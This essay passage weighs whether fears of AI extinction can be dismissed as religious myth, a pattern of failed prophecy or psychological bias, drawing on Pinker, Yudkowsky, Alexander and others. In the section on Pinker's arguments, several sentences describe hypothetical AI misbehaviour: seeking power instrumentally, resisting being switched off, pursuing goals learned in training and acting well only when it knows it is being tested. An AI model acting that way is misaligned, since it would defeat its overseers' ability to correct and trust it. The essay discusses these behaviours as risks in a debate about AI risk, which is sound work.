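Thelot concludes from the parallel that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and finds them interesting mainly as a sign of very old fears. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (November 2026) reported on a British debate in which neither main speaker went that far. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the Singularity with the Rapture, in which God lifts the chosen out of the world. She said that stories of AI destruction also tend to imagine a new order afterward. But she was asking how people describe the danger, and why they so often choose between salvation and annihilation. In earlier work she had argued that prophecies of doom also criticize how people behave in the present, so a story about AI destroying the world can be a moral warning about how people make and use it.

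Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who worked on AI in the House of Lords, accepted that the language of the warnings resembles prophecy but denied that this makes them a myth. He said political leaders had failed to take them seriously for a decade while AI spread through warfare, health care and education faster than the public could discuss it. Croft's examples show that AI already has serious effects, but neither they nor the likeness to religion establishes whether AI could cause extinction, which needs a separate argument.

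### The record of failed predictions

The forecast depends on the record of earlier warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. In an essay for CSIS, Lewis calls AI the latest of many panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, and in the early 1970s writers thought the Earth, which now has 8 billion people, could not sustain 4 billion.

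Most of Mueller's examples are about war. Soon after the Second World War, the diplomat Joseph Grew said a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in the world. When the Cold War ended, people became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and then about AI. Mueller complains that today's alarmists are "more cagey". If someone gives extinction a 10 percent chance and it doesn't happen, they can say they were 90 percent right.

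It is a fair complaint about any single forecast, but a long enough series of forecasts can be tested. Suppose 20 independent warnings each have a 10 percent chance of coming true. The chance that none of them does is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If 50 independent warnings each had a 10 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them would be false is about 0.005, so 50 false alarms would be strong evidence that 10 percent was too high. Mueller's examples don't provide that evidence, because Grew and Morgenthau said that war was certain or that nothing could prevent it, rather than giving it a 10 percent chance. Their failed predictions are a good reason to distrust certainty about AI, including Yudkowsky and Soares's title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but a weaker reason to doubt people who think catastrophe is unlikely but possible.

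Some warnings may also have not come true because people acted on them. Mueller agrees with a newspaper editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. He also cites *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller that predicted people would soon have to choose between destruction and abolishing nuclear weapons. Neither happened, but Pinker notes that the world has cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 percent. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, but restraint is less likely if nobody gives a reason for it.

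### What survivors can observe

Nobody can look back on a prediction of extinction that came true. If the inhabitants of ten planets all received the same warning and nine of the ten civilizations died out, the people on the tenth planet would have a record of only false alarms. They would have the same record if all ten planets had been safe.

This reply doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions on the critics' lists, because people would have been around to notice a worldwide famine or the return of Christ. Survival is also still some evidence of safety. A man who survives a hundred rounds of Russian roulette should suspect that the gun is empty, even though he could never have observed himself losing. But survival is weaker evidence against a danger people haven't yet faced, such as superintelligence, than against one they have faced many times.

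### Y2K

The Y2K bug was a real defect in software. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that power plants could fail and planes could crash, and some Christians saw the bug as a sign of the end times. But 1 January 2000 passed almost without incident. Pinker calls the Y2K scare a delusion and thinks the fear that AI could annihilate humanity is a 21st-century version of it.

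His best evidence is that many countries and small businesses did nothing to prepare for Y2K and had no problems. Very few programs both contained the bug and relied heavily on the current year. He compares the programmers who took credit to a man selling elephant repellent. By contrast, Hughes reports that many analysts believe the repairs averted potential catastrophes, and he counts Y2K as a case where apocalyptic anxiety led to useful action. Whether all the spending was necessary remains controversial.

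Planes didn't fall in the unprepared countries either, which is good evidence that the worst predictions were wrong but weaker evidence that the repairs achieved nothing. Some of those countries may have depended less on computers, or used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The repairs may have prevented many smaller failures even if the wilder scenarios were always fantasy.

Pinker cites the Y2K panic but doesn't claim that it proves other warnings false. He also argues that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control without testing it. These arguments are about AI itself and would be just as strong or weak if the Y2K panic had never happened.

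### Which cases to count

Every version of the forecast depends on the choice of reference class. The class that suits the critics best is probably the list of predicted apocalypses that Thelot cites, which has more than 200 entries, mostly religious. A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt after *s* successes in *n* attempts:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) = (0 + 1) / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.005

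The formula gives a probability of half a percent. It starts from even odds, which is far too high for most prophecies, so the result isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. But past failures can't reduce the estimate to zero without a further reason to think that such a prediction can't come true.

Other reference classes give different answers. Many people ignored or played down the dangers of tobacco and leaded petrol, which did enormous harm. In 2008, Hughes suggested that the world might have too little apocalyptic anxiety about emerging plagues to make governments prepare, and Covid-19 later killed millions of people. Collecting only false alarms or only neglected dangers gives a misleading picture of how often warnings are right. A fair count would include both, and would need a rule for what qualifies as a warning that doesn't depend on how it turned out.

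Pinker's own essay contains two more reference classes, species and civilizations. He says that at least 99 percent of all species are extinct and that a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. He also says that most civilizations that ever existed have been destroyed. Talk of AI doom resembles the failed prophecies, but if the warnings about what superintelligence could do are right, a civilization facing a stronger rival may be the closer comparison.

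## Does showing a bias show that the fear is wrong?

Even if the critics are right that people fear AI because films frightened them or because the story reminds them of the Book of Revelation, AI could still be dangerous, just as a hypochondriac can still get cancer. To show that the fear is mistaken, a critic has to infer whether a belief is true from how people came to hold it. Yudkowsky ended the 2008 chapter with a warning about that inference.

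### The final caution

Yudkowsky warns that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will look like the product of at least one psychological error. Psychologists have described so many biases that a critic can nearly always find one that fits. Worry about AI might come from relying on vivid examples, for instance, and calm from overconfidence. If these diagnoses fit true beliefs about as often as false ones, they can't help anyone tell whether a belief is true.

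He therefore asks critics to refute the factual claims first, writing, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He thinks people are tempted to argue from psychology because knowing a little of it lets them debate subjects they have no technical knowledge of.

Yudkowsky's example is a novel in which an asteroid destroys civilization. A reader might call it apocalyptic, and a sign that the author can't cope with a complex technological society. That might be fair criticism of the novel, but it wouldn't help anyone estimate the yearly probability of an asteroid strike, which requires astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about the writer Joel Garreau, who seemed to find a slow rise in a mind's abilities a more mature idea than a very fast one. The speed of the rise is a technical question, and an unsophisticated scenario can still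 be correct.

The advice is harder to follow than the asteroid example suggests because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, forecasters of AI extinction have nothing like the astronomers' models and records. Most people also can't check the technical claims themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who make them, and psychology is relevant to that decision.

Yudkowsky thinks people are better off knowing about biases. He considers the conjunction fallacy a fairly safe accusation, because a critic who makes it will naturally list the details that make a scenario improbable, and people can then argue about those. But he doubts that an expert on bias who couldn't read physics equations could check the work of physicists who knew nothing about bias. Ideally the same person would know both subjects.

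Yudkowsky worries most about people using research on bias selectively. In one set of experiments, Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, and the answer fell outside 42.6 percent of the time. Yudkowsky warns that people who remember such findings only when an opponent sounds certain become slower to change their minds, and would have been better off never hearing of the research. The finding should trouble anyone who is 99 percent sure that AI will kill everyone or 99 percent sure that it won't.

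The caution applies to Yudkowsky's own argument too. He gives about ten reasons why people might not act on a real existential risk. For example, they may prefer charities that are more likely to achieve something, or search harder for reassurance than for reasons to worry. He was answering people who ask why so few are acting if the risk is real, and his list answers them well by showing that inaction is weak evidence of safety. The list isn't evidence that the danger is real, because people would also do nothing about a danger that didn't exist. Anyone who treated it as such would be making the critics' mistake in reverse. Yudkowsky argued separately that AI is dangerous, in another chapter of the same book.

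### When the cause of a belief matters

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unsupported because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that they believe this only because of the pill should stop relying on the belief until they find some evidence. But Napoleon did lose, and learning about the pill gives them no reason to believe that he didn't.

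The same reasoning applies to other people's alarm. Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance and then learns that many experts are alarmed. The reader thinks such alarm is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds of catastrophe were 1 to 19, and the news multiplies them by nine:

9 / (9 + 19) ≈ 0.32

The estimate rises from 5 to 32 percent. Suppose a critic then proves that the experts would be just as alarmed if AI were safe. Their alarm is no longer evidence either way, so the odds go back to 1 to 19 and the estimate to 5 percent, not zero. If the critic only partly succeeds, and the alarm is still three times as likely if the danger is real, the estimate is about 14 percent.

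This is the best case for psychological evidence. The critic has cut the estimate from 32 percent to 5 without saying anything about how AI works, so Yudkowsky's question about what psychology matters is too dismissive when people are relying on experts' word. But to push the estimate below 5 percent, the critic needs something else, such as an argument about AI itself.

The starting estimate may also depend on other people's alarm. If the reader took the 5 percent from a survey of AI researchers, and the critic then debunks the researchers' views, the reader has no estimate to go back to and needs a new one, which the debunking argument can't supply.

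A critic also has to show that the supposed cause produced the belief. Alexander tested a claim of this kind in October 2026, when commentators were saying that AI companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices or to win regulations that shut out competitors. He looked for people without that motive and found that experts outside the companies were just as worried as those inside, and that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against the commercial explanation. Critics who blame films or religion could similarly check whether researchers who grew up without those stories worry less. The result would be much better evidence than the resemblance between the stories and the fear.

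### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge whether a claim is true only by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are unreliable evidence about chemistry, but chemists had other ways to test the idea, and benzene does have a ring. Similarly, even if the idea of an AI takeover came from science fiction, people may since have found good reasons to think one could happen.

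In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for a common version of the mistake, which is to assume that an opponent is wrong and go straight on to explain how they came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Lewis also imagined someone who believes he has a lot of money in the bank. People can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by adding up his accounts, not by studying his mind. If the total is lower than he thought, they can then ask why he got it wrong.

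A debunking argument avoids these mistakes if it concludes only that the belief lacks support. The critic must also show that the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, and that the believer has no other good reason for it. This may be easy if someone's only source is *The Terminator*. It is much harder with researchers who have published long arguments for their fears. A critic may persuade people not to take these researchers' word for it, but would still have to answer their arguments.

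### Pinker's arguments about AI

Pinker largely accepts this standard. "Of course, people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real," he wrote in 2018. But he also claims that estimates of unprecedented risks only reflect how confident someone feels. He argues that even fitting a curve to past wars or cyberattacks doesn't help much, because the extreme cases are too scattered for a reliable fit. If he is right, biases that affect confidence matter. This is a legitimate debunking argument, but it leaves the size of the risk unknown, and Pinker wants to say the risk is small.

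He also argues that false alarms do harm. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the 2003 invasion. People who think humanity is finished may also stop trying to fix anything. These are good reasons to be careful with warnings, but they aren't evidence about whether a particular warning is true.

Pinker relies on object-level arguments, which are about AI itself, to show that the risk is small. He gives them one paragraph in that essay and much more space in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from the same book.

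Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is, and not a wish to dominate. Humans want power because they evolved by competing, but engineers design AI, so it needn't share that desire. He is right that being clever doesn't make a system want power. But people who fear AI mostly agree that intelligence can serve any goal, and this is part of why they worry, since a very intelligent system could have a harmful one. They also argue that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after someone switches the system off, so an AI might seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

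Another argument concerns a well-known thought experiment in which people tell an AI to make paper clips and it turns everything into paper clips, including them. Pinker thinks this requires engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what people meant. This is a strong objection to stories in which the AI misunderstands an instruction, but it is weaker against the worry that an AI could fully understand what people wanted and still pursue something else it had learned in training. Such a system might also behave well during tests because it knew they were tests.

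Pinker also doubts that an AI could do much without human help. He points out that even a superintelligent machine would need factories to make faster chips, and that in *2001: A Space Odyssey* an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, had already mocked the idea that people could simply switch off such machines, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". The need for factories is a better argument, at least against a very sudden takeover, but it is weaker if people gradually let AI run the factories.

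Part of the case is out of date. In 2018 Pinker knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and he considered the concept barely coherent. He described the systems of the time as idiot savants that could hardly cope with problems outside their training. Leading companies now openly pursue superintelligence, and a single model can write software, translate and prove theorems. His points about goals and testing don't depend on that description.

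### The quarrel over sources

Some of Pinker's critics objected more to his scholarship. In 2018 Torres, who studies existential risk, published a long critique of the book's chapter on the subject, followed by a shorter essay in January 2019. Torres accused Pinker of quoting people out of context, relying on magazine articles for scholarly claims and attacking positions that nobody held. Torres complained, for example, that Pinker had listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among experts who weren't worried about AI.

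In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who had written a paper with Torres, endorsed the critique and said it should end any belief in Pinker as an honest scholar. He wrote that he had explained at a panel in Brussels in October 2017 why an AI might seek power as a means to other ends, and that minutes later Pinker made an argument Haggstrom had already answered. Haggstrom attributed Pinker's errors to a wish to "paint a rosy picture of the world".

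Pinker replied to Torres in an email that he let a blogger publish. He said he had used the quotations because they were well put, and had not implied that their authors agreed with him. He pointed out that the same article by Russell gave reasons for optimism. He thought Russell was imagining machines without obvious safeguards, which any engineer would build anyway, and then announcing that the machines needed them. He also suggested that Torres was attacking the book because it threatened Torres's career.

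Haggstrom attributed Pinker's view to optimism, and Pinker attributed Torres's to professional interest. Neither relied only on psychology, since Haggstrom first cited specific errors and Pinker also answered specific charges. But Pinker's remark about Torres's career doesn't help anyone decide whether a quotation was misleading.

Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey on the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking, and Zencey later told him that its seductiveness didn't make it wrong. In the email, Pinker agreed. He said he rejected Zencey's own warnings about the environment for a different reason, that they ignored people's capacity for innovation.

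The dispute matters most for Pinker's claim that most AI experts weren't seriously worried about the danger. That claim relies on trust in the experts, so it matters whether he described their views correctly. His argument that intelligence isn't the same as a wish to dominate doesn't depend on whether the chapter's quotations are misleading.

### The exchange with Alexander

The argument resumed on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's resignation post, when Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He said that Pinker had done enough calling people paranoid and should defend his position against someone who would push back. He also accused Pinker of making, or helping to spread, the claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. If Pinker did argue that way, he committed the fallacy called Bulverism,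 which is to assume that a belief is wrong and explain why people hold it without first showing that it is wrong.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (26 September 2026), Pinker declined to debate, calling such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praised Alexander and apologized for any unintended offence. He said he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. But he still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

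A diagnosis of bias can be hard to separate from an argument about AI. In a 2014 comment that Haggstrom quotes, Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He was diagnosing the people who imagine the dystopias, but he was also arguing that intelligence needn't come with a desire for power. A reader can ignore the diagnosis and still consider the argument.

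Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He admitted that he had proposed a debate because he considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage, not because he wanted to find the truth. But he answered the arguments before turning to the personal complaints.

Alexander began with Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to humans to superintelligence. In Pinker's view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI language model, is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs no more precise definition. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing poetry and predicting political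 events. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no reason to expect that to happen just below human ability.

Alexander also went through Pinker's earlier doubts. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by September 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker had doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander thought Pinker was now just being stubborn.

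This record is a fair reason to give less weight to Pinker's expectations about what AI will be able to do. Calling him stubborn adds little. Pinker may still be right that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, but that gives people little protection if AI surpasses them in each ability that matters. Better performance also doesn't show what a system's goals will be, so Alexander's reply doesn't weaken Pinker's argument about domination.

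On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer essay, which opens with the extinction ending of *AI 2027*. He notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance prediction markets gave Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. The two events are unrelated, so the comparison isn't an argument against Alexander's estimate, although it makes the estimate sound absurd.

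Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points", a shorter version of his 2018 argument. Robbins also identifies a more useful disagreement. Pinker thinks people are protected because AI depends on chips and electricity that they supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. The two could learn something about whether this will happen by watching how much control companies and governments give to AI.

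### Forecasts of AI progress

Both the specialists and the superforecasters in the tournament that began in 2022 expected too little AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had again underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

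Todd had expected more progress than most, but he also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054, but it solved one in 2026.

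These results are evidence against the idea that people generally exaggerate what AI can do. They also support Alexander's view of the pace of progress over Pinker's. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. He chose which forecasts to score and had argued that very capable AI might come soon, but his main comparisons are with published numbers that anyone can check.

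The extinction at the end of *AI 2027* is a different kind of prediction, because it depends on AI's goals and on how well people control it. Todd's review also gives a reason to be careful about inferring consequences from abilities. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, even though AI had become far more capable than they predicted.
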